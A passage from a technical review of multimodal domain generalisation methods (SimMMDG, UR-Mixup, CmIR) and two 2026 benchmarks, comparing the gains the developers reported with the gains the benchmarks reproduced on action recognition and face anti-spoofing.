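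Mixing bands does help. Without shuffling, it gave Lin and colleagues an HTER of 8.28%, whereas mixing the modalities patch by patch, without splitting them into bands, gave about 9.5% with or without shuffling. They suggest that patchwise mixing leaves crude local traces that the heads can exploit. This is plausible, but it implies that the heads may succeed by using shortcuts, which is the weakness of the theory.

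The parts of Asymmetric IRM matter about equally. Without its gradient penalty, the HTER is 9.58%, and without its angular loss, it is 9.54%.

None of these figures comes with a measure of spread over training runs, and the choice of settings may matter even more than variation between runs. RiSe adds four weighted terms to its classification loss, and Lin and colleagues varied the weights to show that the method isn't sensitive to them. In most of those trials the HTER was around 9–9.5%, which is below the 9.98% of MMDG++ but well above the 7.70% reported for RiSe. If they chose the weights using results on the unseen datasets, which they don't rule out, most of RiSe's lead over MMDG++ comes from that choice.

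### SimMMDG: a shared half and a specific half

SimMMDG (Dong et al., 2023) almost reverses the aim of MMSD by pulling some of the features of different modalities together. It splits each encoder's output in two, so that half of the 2,304 video features are "shared" and the other half are "specific" to video.

A contrastive loss shapes the shared half. Let $z_i$ be the shared features of one modality of one clip, after a small projection network, and let $P(i)$ be all the other features in the batch with the same label, from any modality. The loss is

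$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \sum_i \frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i} e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.1 .$$

Suppose we compare the sound from a clip of cutting with one picture of cutting and one of washing. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.5, the fraction is 0.98 and the loss is small. If both are 0.5, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is larger. Training therefore moves the sound of cutting towards pictures of cutting, whichever kitchen they were recorded in.

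For this loss, the picture from another cutting clip is as good a match as the clip's own picture, so the model gets no reward for matching a particular knife stroke with the sound it makes. If the loss reached its ideal value, the shared features would be the same for all clips of an action, and only the label would link the modalities. The camera bits would also disappear from the shared half, because each bit varies at random among examples with the same label.

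They could survive in the specific half. SimMMDG shapes that half mainly through a distance loss, which pushes it away from the shared half of the same modality:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = -\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|E_s^m - E_c^m\big\|^2 ,$$

where $E_s^m$ is the specific half and $E_c^m$ the shared half. Distance is a poor stand-in for new information. If the shared half is (1, 2) and the specific half is (−1, −2), they are far apart, but one is just the other with its sign reversed. The classifier receives both halves, so nothing in these losses stops it from using a spurious combination of specific features.

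A third loss trains small networks to translate each modality's features into those of the others. Dong and colleagues use it to keep the specific features meaningful, and the translated features can replace those of a missing input at test time. But the better one modality predicts another, the more dependent the two are, so this loss also conflicts with the aim of MMSD.

They justify keeping a modality-specific half of the features with a theorem about aligning too much. Suppose video alone provides 0.9 bits of information about the label and sound alone provides 0.3. If the two had identical features, those features could contain at most the 0.3 bits available from sound. The best cross-entropy loss would then be at least 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 bits worse than with the raw inputs. The theorem is correct and shows how forcing all the modalities to agree can lose useful information, but it doesn't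 involve a change of domain.

### What SimMMDG gained

Dong and colleagues compared SimMMDG with ordinary training on EPIC-Kitchens:

| Model | Accuracy in unseen kitchens |
|---|---|
| Video, ordinary | 55.82% |
| Video, best of three specialised methods | 59.45% |
| Video and audio, ordinary | 53.34% |
| Video and audio, SimMMDG | 63.24% |
| Video, audio and flow, ordinary | 57.61% |
| Video, audio and flow, SimMMDG | 67.19% |

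The ordinary fused model has a target deficit of 2.48 points, larger than the one in Yarici and AlRegib's experiment. But the SimMMDG paper's ablation lists 55.45% for a version with none of SimMMDG's losses, which would reduce the deficit to under half a point. With SimMMDG, the fused model leads the ordinary video model by 7.42 points and the best specialised video model, which is the fairer comparison, by 3.79 points.

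The ablation also tests splitting the features into shared and specific halves. The contrastive loss alone reached 58.67% accuracy. Adding the split without a distance loss lowered this to 57.77%, and adding the distance loss raised it to 61.18%. Adding translation as well raised it to 63.24%, compared with 59.09% for contrast and translation without the split. So a specific half helps only when training makes it differ from the shared half, even if distance is a crude way to do this.

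Dong and colleagues also tested SimMMDG without a domain shift, by pooling the three kitchens and splitting the clips into training and test sets. Accuracy rose from 64.9% with ordinary training to 76.4%, a gain of 11.5 points, which is at least as large as the gains in unseen kitchens. The problem that SimMMDG corrects therefore lowers accuracy as much in familiar kitchens as in new ones, which fits undertrained encoders better than reliance on cues that hold only in the source domains.

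The test with one source domain, however, gives some evidence that part of SimMMDG's benefit may come from ignoring what differs between domains. On EPIC-Kitchens, it gained 3.60 points when trained on one kitchen and 9.90 when trained on two. Its contrastive loss can pull together clips from different kitchens only if the training data include more than one. On HAC, though, the gains were closer together, at 6.07 and 7.03 points.

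The terms "shared" and "specific" can be misleading because they describe how features relate to modalities, not domains. The look of a knife is specific to video but carries over from kitchen to kitchen, while the link between loudness and motion in the quiet kitchen involves both modalities and does not carry over. Separating shared features from specific ones therefore separates lasting features from spurious ones only by chance.

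### Mixing examples in a unified space

In their 2025 paper comparing jointly and separately trained kitchen encoders, Huang and colleagues propose a similar split for a different purpose. They wanted to apply methods that work for unimodal models to several modalities at once.

One such method is Mixup, which blends two training examples and their labels. A blend of 70% "cutting" and 30% "washing" gets a label with the same proportions. Huang and colleagues argue that blending each modality separately can make the classifier learn from examples whose modalities conflict. In their illustration, a blend of the same two actions looks like running in optical flow and like eating in video.

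Their remedy gives each modality two encoders. One produces "general" features, $z$, and the other "specific" features, $\bar z$. A contrastive loss like SimMMDG's pulls the general features together by action. Instead of a distance loss, the method minimises an estimated upper bound on the mutual information between the two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}\big[\log q(\bar z \mid z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled pairs}}\big[\log q(\bar z \mid z)\big].$$

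Here $q$ is a network that predicts the specific features from the general ones. If its predictions are no better for true pairs than for shuffled pairs, the difference is zero. A sign-reversed copy, which satisfied the distance loss, would be easy to predict and would give a large difference. In the ablation with supervised contrast, the model trained with this loss scored 64.77% in unseen kitchens, compared with 63.82% for a loss based on squared error.

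The method, UR-Mixup, then blends only the general features. A decoder combines each blend with the original specific features to make a new training example. The label describes the general features, so all the modalities change together.

The results on HAC, averaged over unseen domains, show what this achieved for video and audio:

| Training method | Video-only model | Fused model | Fused minus video-only |
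|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.07% | 63.11% | −4.96 |
| JiGen | 70.41% | 65.80% | −4.61 |
| Mixup | 71.12% | 66.41% | −4.71 |
| UR-JiGen | – | 71.40% | – |
| UR-Mixup | – | 72.36% | – |

(JiGen cuts an example into pieces, shuffles them and trains the network to identify the order. UR-JiGen does this with general features from several modalities.)

These large deficits on the target domain persist even with two methods designed for unseen domains. UR-Mixup beats the ordinary fused model by 9.25 points, but it beats a video-only model with plain Mixup by only 1.24 points. Most of its improvement therefore offsets the harm of adding audio.

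On this dataset, the ordinary fused model seems to lose accuracy mainly when it combines the modalities, rather than in its video encoder. Tested alone, that encoder scored 67.60%, only half a point below one trained separately and 4.49 points above the full fused model. With UR-Mixup, the video encoder scored 71.64% alone and the fused model scored 72.36%, so adding audio no longer reduced accuracy, but it raised it by less than a point.

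Adding audio to video hurt performance on HAC in Huang and colleagues' experiment but helped in the later benchmark by Dong and colleagues. The two groups' video-only models differ by only 1.3 points, while their fused models differ by almost six, so the harm Huang and colleagues found may come from their training set-up.

With all three inputs, UR-Mixup reached 67.79% on EPIC-Kitchens and 73.40% on HAC. It beat Fan and colleagues' earlier method by only 0.43 and 0.96 points, and the paper's tables give no spread for either.

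### CmIR: causal features and environment-specific ones

SimMMDG and UR-Mixup don't use domain labels, and neither defines what makes a feature lasting. In CmIR, Mai and Han start from such a definition. They assume that each modality $X_m$ has an invariant part, which influences the label, and a spurious part, which varies with the environment and has no link of its own to the label. In a video review, the words and a sincere expression might be invariant, while a habitual smile might be spurious.

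An encoder produces an estimate of each part, $Z_m^{\text{inv}}$ and $Z_m^{\text{spu}}$, and the prediction uses only the invariant ones. The objective is

$$\min\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_1\sum_m \mathcal{R}_{\text{inv}}^{(m)} + \lambda_2\sum_m I\big(Z_m^{\text{inv}}; Z_m^{\text{spu}}\big) + \lambda_3\sum_m \big\|X_m - r_m(Z_m^{\text{inv}}, Z_m^{\text{spu}})\big\|^2 .$$

Three constraints accompany the prediction loss. The invariance constraint $\mathcal{R}_{\text{inv}}$ penalises differences between environments in the probability of the label given the invariant features. The mutual information constraint keeps the two parts from containing the same information. The reconstruction constraint requires a decoder $r_m$ to recover the original features from both parts, so that the split loses no information.

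Mai and Han write that reconstruction also prevents degenerate splits, but the constraints allow one. If the encoder puts everything into the spurious part and makes the invariant part a constant, reconstruction is perfect and the mutual information is zero. The invariance constraint also holds if the mix of labels is the same everywhere, as they assume. Only the prediction loss trains the encoder to put useful features in the invariant part.

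The assumption about labels is also strong, because it excludes kitchens that differ in how much cutting and washing people do, and hospitals that differ in their share of pneumonia patients.

#### The theorem on worst-case error

Mai and Han support the approach with a theorem that compares a predictor based on invariant features, $h_{\text{inv}}$, with one based on the raw inputs, $h_{\text{raw}}$. It concludes that

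$$\max_{e}\, R^e(h_{\text{inv}}) < \max_{e}\, R^e(h_{\text{raw}}),$$

where the maximum runs over the test environments. The theorem assumes that the invariant features predict the label in the same way in every possible environment. It also assumes that their mutual information with the input exceeds some positive constant, and that the loss is bounded and changes smoothly enough with the prediction.

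These assumptions don't guarantee that the raw-input predictor has a higher worst-case error. If the family of predictors is large enough to include the encoder, the raw-input predictor could compute the invariant features itself and ignore the rest, just as a fused network can set the weights of an extra input to zero. Its worst-case error would then be the same.

Even a raw predictor that relies on a spurious cue can have a lower worst-case error than one that uses only invariant features. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and a cue is right 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. A predictor that follows the cue has a worst-case error of 30%. Suppose also that the invariant feature is the colour of the wall, which is unrelated to the label in every environment. This feature meets the invariance assumption and contains plenty of information about the input, but a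 predictor that uses only this feature has an error of 50%. The theorem would need to assume that the invariant features contain enough information about the label, not just about the input, and to specify how the raw predictor was trained.

With those additions, the conclusion would be sensible, but it would apply only to a raw predictor that has learned a cue from the source domains and is tested in environments where that cue fails badly.

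#### Environments made of noise

Datasets of video reviews often lack environment labels, so Mai and Han simulate environments by randomly assigning each example to one and adding a different amount of noise to the features in each environment.

Random assignment leaves the spurious correlation in place. If smiling speakers give positive reviews 80% of the time in the training data, they do so in every simulated environment. The constraint therefore cannot detect that the correlation is spurious, just as it cannot when green goes with "cow" equally often in all source domains.

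Noise does affect how well the network can detect the smile. Suppose a smile score averages +1 in positive reviews and −1 in negative ones, with normally distributed noise. At a score of 1, the probability of a positive review is 0.88 if the noise has a variance of 1, but only 0.62 if the variance is 4. The probability differs between the simulated environments, so the constraint penalises the score. But it would penalise a score for sincere delight in the same way. The constraint can therefore favour features that the network can still detect under noise, whether or not they are causal.

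Mai and Han report that CmIR achieves state-of-the-art results on standard and out-of-distribution benchmarks, and performs especially well on out-of-distribution and noisy data. One would expect this training to improve performance under noise. The gains on out-of-distribution data are weaker evidence that CmIR found causal features, because new recordings can also differ in quality. A better test would keep recording quality the same and select reviews so that smiles accompany positive opinions in training and negative ones in testing.

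### The cost of discarding an unstable cue

A cue whose reliability changes may still be informative in the target domain, so the approaches above are not always right to assume that a model should ignore it. The exclusive-or example illustrates this, with two lasting cues that are each right 75% of the time and a joint cue whose reliability $q$ depends on the domain.

A classifier that discards the joint cue has an accuracy of 75%. One that always follows it, as ordinary training does if the cue is right more than 90% of the time in the source, has an accuracy of $q$. A third option is to trust the lasting cues when they agree and use the joint cue only to break ties. The lasting cues are both right 56.25% of the time and disagree 37.5% of the time, so this gives

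$$0.5625 + 0.375\,q .$$

| Reliability in the target domain, $q$ | Discard the cue | Always follow it | Use it to break ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 75% | 80% | 86% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 75% | 20% | 64% |

If the cue weakens without reversing, using it to break ties is never worse than discarding it and can be much better, but discarding it is safer if it reverses. Discarding therefore suits developers who want a worst-case guarantee, like the one Mai and Han seek. Developers who care about average accuracy should keep the cue as a tie-breaker if $q$ is likely to stay above 50%.

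An invariance constraint doesn't make this distinction. It penalises a cue that is right 95% of the time in one source domain and 80% in another, even though that cue is more reliable in both domains than either lasting cue.

Some methods keep unstable information. RiSe uses a loss that preserves the identity of the source dataset in the direction of its features, and removing that loss raises its HTER by almost two points. UR-Mixup puts domain-specific information into its specific features, then returns them to the network through the decoder. But neither result shows that an unstable cue helped the prediction itself, since both losses also change the features in other ways.

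A developer could estimate how much the model should rely on joint features by withholding each source domain in turn. The model would train on the remaining domains with several different limits on how strongly those features may affect the prediction, and the developer would keep the limit that works best on the withheld domains. Three source domains allow only three such trials, and none would reveal a cue that holds in all three domains but reverses in the target.

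## Independent benchmarks of the training methods

Most of the evidence for these training methods comes from their developers, and each group tuned and tested in its own way. In 2026 two groups published comparisons that each tested methods under the same rules, and both named their benchmark MMDG-Bench. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, by Dong and colleagues, appeared in May and compares existing methods. *MMDG-Bench*, by Zhan and colleagues, appeared in June and mainly tests new combinations of older techniques. In both comparisons, specialised methods usually beat ordinary training, but by much less than some of their developers had reported.

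DomainBed, published in 2020 by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the IRM paper, compared 14 algorithms on seven image datasets. Dong and colleagues recount that carefully tuned ERM matched or beat many of the specialised methods, and that much of the earlier progress came from inconsistent testing. They set out to repeat the comparison with several modalities.

Their benchmark isn't fully independent, since they or their co-authors developed four of the eight specialised methods it tests. But their conclusion, that the methods add little, doesn't favour their own work.

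### Ninety-five transfers under one set of rules

Dong and colleagues cover action recognition on EPIC-Kitchens and HAC, motor faults at four running speeds, and sentiment in two English video collections and one Chinese one. They trained 7,402 networks for 95 transfers from source to target, counting each combination of inputs separately.

The eight specialised methods are SimMMDG, MBCD, GMP, Fan and colleagues' CMRF, RNA-Net, which equalises the size of the modalities' features, MOOSA, which adds translation and jigsaw tasks, NEL, which discourages one modality from dominating the features, and JAT, which uses adversarial training to remove domain information. All methods use the same data splits, encoders, optimiser and batch size. For each method and dataset, Dong and colleagues tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, and chose the settings with the highest accuracy on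 held-out source data. They then trained with those settings on two more random seeds and averaged the three results.

ERM was probably not tuned in the same sense as the eight specialised methods. The published search ranges cover those methods' loss weights and other special settings, but include neither an entry for ERM nor the learning rate. ERM therefore probably ran with one fixed configuration, while each competitor had eleven. Too little tuning would then handicap ERM most, although Dong and colleagues argue that it handicaps every method equally. Label smoothing alone added 1.12 points to plain fusion in Yarici and AlRegib's kitchen experiments, so a proper search might have closed part of the gap.

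### How far specialised methods beat ERM

These are average accuracies on unseen domains, with several source domains:

| Task and inputs | ERM | Mean of eight specialised methods | Best specialised method | Lead of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens: video, audio | 59.78% | 62.7% | 64.87% (MBCD) | 5.09 |
| EPIC-Kitchens: video, audio, flow | 63.02% | 66.1% | 68.09% (SimMMDG) | 5.07 |
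| HAC: video, audio | 68.93% | 69.6% | 70.95% (MOOSA) | 2.02 |
| HAC: video, audio, flow | 67.89% | 70.1% | 71.41% (CMRF) | 3.52 |
| Motor faults: vibration, sound | 69.90% | 73.2% | 78.23% (MOOSA) | 8.33 |
| Sentiment: video, audio, text | 65.63% | 64.3% | 66.60% (MOOSA) | 0.97 |

Dong and colleagues call the improvements marginal. That is fair for sentiment, where the average specialised method does worse than ERM, and for HAC with video and audio, but less so for the kitchens. Over both action datasets and all four combinations of inputs, specialised methods beat ERM in 60 of 64 comparisons. However, the last column shows the best of eight methods, chosen after seeing the target scores, and a developer couldn't have known which to pick. For example, MBCD leads in the kitchens with video and audio but comes last on motor faults, behind ERM.

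The specialised methods' lead over ERM in the kitchens also depends on the encoders. When Dong and colleagues replaced the convolutional encoders for video and audio with transformers, MBCD's lead shrank from 5.09 points to 0.69, and SimMMDG and MOOSA fell below ERM. On HAC, the best of the four specialised methods tested with transformers led ERM by 1.50 points.

For the convolutional encoders, the spread over seeds is available only for HAC with video and audio, where MOOSA leads ERM by 2.02 points. The reported standard deviations are 1.26 for MOOSA and 1.59 for ERM. ERM's figure is the plain average of its standard deviations on the three targets (1.78, 1.71 and 1.29), which equals the standard deviation of its mean accuracy only if the three accuracies rise and fall together from seed to seed. If they vary independently, the correct figure is about 0.9. MOOSA's figure has the same problem.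 With three seeds each, the lead is between 1.7 and 2.9 standard errors. MOOSA also ranked first or second under every seed, while ERM ranked between fifth and seventh, so the lead is probably real, though small.

More source data helped more than a better method. With video and audio, going from one source kitchen to two raised ERM's score by 8.53 points, while switching to MBCD raised it by 5.09. On motor faults, going from one source speed to three raised ERM's score by 27.27 points. Dong and colleagues credit the diversity of the domains, but they did not hold the number of examples fixed, and the added domains also brought more examples.

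They also trained "oracle" models on the target domain. On HAC with video and audio, the oracle reached 92.81%, almost 22 points above MOOSA. In the kitchens it reached 71.05%, about 6 points above MBCD. An oracle has only one domain to learn from, so its score isn't an upper limit. In the first kitchen, which has only 1,978 clips, the oracle scored 60.23%, while MBCD scored 59.38% without training on any of those clips.

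An oracle is trained on the target domain, so it can show whether an extra modality helps when there is no domain shift. Adding audio to video and flow slightly lowered the oracle's score on both datasets, from 75.58% to 74.54% in the kitchens and from 91.95% to 91.67% on HAC. These gaps could be noise. But if audio doesn't help a model trained on the target domain, domain shift isn't needed to explain why it doesn't help on an unseen one.

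### Wind, blur and missing inputs

Dong and colleagues added wind noise to the audio of HAC clips or blurred the video, then tested the models trained on clean clips. Wind noise changed average accuracy by +0.09 to −4.22 points, and blur lowered it by 7.97 to 12.82 points. SimMMDG dropped from second place on clean clips to seventh on blurred ones, and ERM did better on blurred clips than four of the eight specialised methods.

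Seven of the eight specialised methods were more accurate with no sound than with windy sound, by up to 1.54 points. A network that could recognise and ignore bad audio should do about equally well in both cases, so the specialised training did not teach the networks to ignore a bad input. It may have made them more sensitive to it, since ERM did better with windy sound than with none.

Withholding the video instead lowered accuracy by between 36.50 and 43.93 points. To reduce these losses, Dong and colleagues trained ERM with random modality dropout, which hides one input in some of the training examples. This raised accuracy by 4.14 points with audio alone and 1.07 with video alone, and left accuracy with both inputs almost unchanged (68.88%, compared with 68.93% without dropout). Dropout also discourages the model from using cues that need both inputs. If such cues had been greatly reducing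 the plain model's accuracy on HAC, dropout should have improved the result with both inputs, but it didn't. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, since dropout may also have removed joint cues that carry over to new domains.

In tests of motor-fault diagnosis across motor speeds, every method's accuracy was between 16.58% and 27.64% when the inputs were noisy. Guessing among the six motor states would give about 17%. MBCD is designed to balance the modalities, but its accuracy fell from 63.33% on clean signals, the highest of any method, to 16.16% without the sound.

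### Weak audio, extra inputs and the drinking class

Dong and colleagues also ask why the methods gain so little. Audio seems to contribute little because the sound of these clips carries little information about the action, not because the audio encoder is weak. Their audio-only model for HAC, mentioned earlier, had a much stronger transformer encoder and still reached only 28.51%, far below video alone and level with the smaller encoder from the fused ERM model, tested without video. The two encoders aren't perfectly comparable, because the smaller one had trained jointly with video, but an audio-only model by Huang and colleagues also scored only 32.81% on the same dataset.

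The other main cause Dong and colleagues suspect is modality competition. On HAC, three methods designed to reduce it (CMRF, MBCD and GMP) did better with all three inputs than with their best pair, by 1.36, 0.59 and 0.92 points respectively. ERM, RNA-Net, SimMMDG and MOOSA did worse with all three than with their best pair. Dong and colleagues infer that competition is the main bottleneck when a modality is added.

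The kitchen results don't support this. Adding the third input gained CMRF 1.53 points, MBCD 0.14 and GMP 0.36, while SimMMDG, which has no balancing mechanism, gained 3.39. Extra modalities help inconsistently, as the earlier comparisons also showed, but competition between modalities doesn't predict well where they help.

Average accuracy also hides poor results on "drinking". When the target is animals or cartoons, all nine methods score between 3% and 25% on this class, compared with 43% to 58% when the target is humans. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because drinking looks and sounds like eating. The cartoon results are consistent with that explanation. MOOSA has the lowest accuracy on drinking (3.17%) and the highest on eating (59.51%), which would happen if it labelled most drinking cartoons as eating. This remains a guess without a table of which classes the models confused.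 Most of the specialised methods' gains come from easier classes.

Better accuracy didn't bring better confidence estimates. Dong and colleagues tested whether models trained on HAC could tell its clips from kitchen clips, which a deployed system ought to flag as unfamiliar. When cartoons were the target domain, every method had an AUC below 50%, meaning the models tended to rate the kitchen clips as more familiar than the cartoons. ERM's AUC was 46.05%, and all eight specialised methods scored lower.

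The choice of pre-training can matter far more than any of these methods. Without any training on HAC, CLIP reached 91.08% on that dataset from images alone, about 15 points above the best network trained on the source domains, which used transformer encoders. On the kitchen videos, the best general-purpose model tested, a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, reached 39.71%, against 59.78% for ERM. The difference between the datasets may be because cartoons of animals running are common on the web but first-person clips of someone putting down a pan are not.

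### Align the domains first, or fuse the modalities first?

Zhan and colleagues treat the problem as two gaps, one between domains and one between modalities, and ask which to close first. The align-first design applies a domain generalisation technique to each modality separately, then fuses the results. The fuse-first design combines the modalities within each domain, then applies the technique to the fused features.

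All ten variants use the same multimodal components: a contrastive loss, translation between modalities, Gradient-Blending, and a fusion module that passes information through a narrow bottleneck. Each of the two designs comes in five versions. One uses plain ERM, and each of the other four adds one of Mixup, a contrastive loss across domains, MIRO (a penalty based on mutual information) or MMD (a penalty on differences between the domains' feature distributions).

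They tested these with video, audio and optical flow on EPIC-Kitchens and HAC. They also used colour, depth and infrared on three face anti-spoofing datasets, training on two and testing on the third. As baselines, they re-ran existing methods and plain joint training with the same encoders and optimiser.

| Test | Best baseline | Align-first, ERM | Align-first, best | Fuse-first, ERM | Fuse-first, best |
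|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAC, convolutional | 66.78% | 70.17% | 71.48% (MMD) | 71.83% | 72.12% (MMD) |
| EPIC-Kitchens, convolutional | 64.80% | 66.33% | 66.98% (Mixup) | 65.04% | 65.51% (Mixup) |
| HAC, transformer | 78.88% | 75.82% | 76.65% (MMD) | 79.86% | 80.26% (MMD) |
| EPIC-Kitchens, transformer | 63.47% | 66.39% | 69.06% (Mixup, contrastive) | 65.17% | 65.88% (Mixup) |
| Face anti-spoofing (HTER, lower is better) | 20.42% | 18.70% | 18.13% (MIRO) | 19.13% | 14.40% (MMD) |

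The winning variants beat the best baseline by 1.38 to 5.59 points of accuracy, and by 6.02 points of HTER. The 72.12% in the top row is doubtful because the three accuracies used to calculate it average 71.10%, which would be below plain ERM with the same design.

Zhan and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that domain generalisation techniques are the key to these gains. In the kitchen tests with convolutional encoders, plain joint training scored 62.04% and the align-first ERM variant 66.33%, so the multimodal components account for 4.29 points of the best method's 4.94-point gain. Across all the action tests, adding one of the four techniques to ERM raised accuracy in 18 of 32 cases (counting the doubtful one), barely more than half.

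The gains are also inconsistent. With transformers on HAC, all five align-first variants did worse than plain joint training, by 2 to 5 points. In face anti-spoofing, MMD gave the best result when fusion came first and the worst when alignment came first (22.45%). Zhan and colleagues also appear to have chosen the weights of the four techniques for the kitchen data by accuracy on the held-out kitchens, which would inflate their variants' results.

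### Reported gains and reproduced gains

A test that several papers share gives the clearest comparison between the developers' results and the benchmarks. The table shows average accuracies on EPIC-Kitchens with video, audio and flow. The last column is for training on one kitchen, and the others are for training on two.

| Paper | ERM | SimMMDG | CMRF | MBCD | ERM, one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
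| SimMMDG paper | 57.61% | 67.19% | – | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues | 61.20% | 64.20% | 67.36% | – | 54.91% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50.55% | 63.34% | 65.47% | 67.58% | 44.02% |
| Dong and colleagues | 63.02% | 68.09% | 67.11% | 67.34% | 56.49% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 62.04% | 64.80% | 64.12% | – | – |

MBCD's accuracy is almost the same in the benchmark as in its developers' paper, but its gain over ERM falls from 17.03 points to 4.32, and from 16.34 to 4.40 with one source kitchen. SimMMDG's gain falls from 9.58 points to 5.07 in one benchmark and 2.76 in the other. The specialised methods mostly do about as well in the benchmarks as their developers claimed, but ERM does much better than it did in the developers' papers.

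GMP is a partial exception. Its developers reported a gain of 2.30 points on the kitchen dataset, and Dong and colleagues found a gain of 2.85 with video and audio. On HAC, its developers reported a gain of 3.05 points, but Dong and colleagues' results ranged from a loss of 0.21 to a gain of 1.97, depending on the inputs.

The ERM averages for a single source kitchen differ by more than 12 points across papers. Random seeds can't explain this gap, because in the experiments by Wang and colleagues the standard deviation for every pair of kitchens is under 4 points, and their ERM results are below the other two papers' on all six pairs.

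The choice of encoder can change a baseline's accuracy. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, switching to transformers lowered ERM's accuracy by 3.77 points in the kitchens and raised it by 5.80 on HAC. But the low baseline seems to use the same kinds of encoder as the high ones. Another possible explanation for the low baseline is the number of encoder layers trained with the classifier, but varying that number changed accuracy on HAC by only about a point in the tests by Zhan and colleagues.

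The rule for choosing a checkpoint can matter as much. SA-FAS's error nearly doubled once its developers stopped selecting checkpoints on test data. Wang and colleagues and Dong and colleagues nominally use the same rule, selecting on source validation data, but it can still produce different results if training is unstable. Wang and colleagues report that their ERM's accuracy fluctuates strongly from epoch to epoch, so the checkpoint that does best on the source kitchens may do badly on the target.

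Their two-input baselines are also much closer to the benchmark's, by 0.85 to 2.88 points. The large shortfall appears only when ERM uses all three inputs. This suggests an optimisation problem, such as a learning rate that suits two encoders but not three, or features on very different scales. Wang and colleagues normalise each modality's features in MBCD to correct for such differences in scale. If their ERM lacks this step, part of MBCD's reported gain comes from normalisation, whose effect they don't measure separately.

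### What remains untested

Dong and colleagues don't cover face anti-spoofing, the task for which researchers have made the strongest claims about multimodal models. Zhan and colleagues do, but the only specialised methods they compare are MMDG and an older transformer. They don't include DADM, MMDG++, RiSe or any method based on IRM. Neither benchmark includes UR-Mixup, and Zhan and colleagues explain that its official code was not available.

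Their face results are also hard to reconcile with the developers'. With CASIA-CeFA as the target, their twelve models have HTERs between 1.08% and 11.48%, while DADM and RiSe have about 17% after training on an additional dataset. With WMCA as the target, their models have at least 32.63%, while RiSe has 0.89%. A difference in method is unlikely to make the easiest target the hardest. The two groups may have used different parts of the datasets. The rankings can't be combined until someone runs all the methods on the same images.

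The benchmarks also do little to compare the specialised methods with unimodal networks. On HAC, Dong and colleagues report 66.75% for video alone and 71.41% for CMRF with all three inputs, the best result in their main comparison. But they don't report what a domain generalisation technique would add to video alone. Huang and colleagues trained a video-only network with Mixup, and it scored 71.12%, almost the same as CMRF. The figures come from different laboratories, so they don't prove that the extra modalities are useless, but a benchmark could easily test this.

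Zhan and colleagues do try to measure how stable the relations between modalities are. They extract features with frozen encoders and average them over each class. For domain $d$, a matrix $M^{(d)}$ then records how strongly class $i$ in one modality relates to class $j$ in another. Their score, CMRS, is the average rank correlation between the matrices of two domains:

$$\text{CMRS} = \binom{|D|}{2}^{-1} \sum_{d<d'} \text{Spearman}\big(M^{(d)}, M^{(d')}\big).$$

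For video and audio, the score is 0.748 ± 0.052 on the kitchen dataset and 0.710 ± 0.150 on HAC. Zhan and colleagues advise aligning first when the relations are stable and fusing first when they aren't, which matches the results on these two datasets. But the difference in scores is well within the spread, and two datasets can't establish a rule. They count face anti-spoofing as a third confirmation, but it is a weak one, because fusing first gave a lower error in only two of five cases when both designs used the same technique.

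The score would also miss the correlations that matter most here. In the example with two camera bits, each bit averages one-half in both classes and both domains, so the matrices would not change when the exclusive-or of the bits stopped predicting the label. Averaging over a class also hides whether loudness and motion occur together within single clips. Because the encoders are frozen, the score describes the data rather than what a trained network has learned from them.

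The re-pairing experiment proposed earlier for the kitchens would test the trained networks directly. It combines the video of one clip with the sound of another clip of the same action. It requires no new training, so either group could run it on any networks they have kept, whether trained with ERM or a specialised method.
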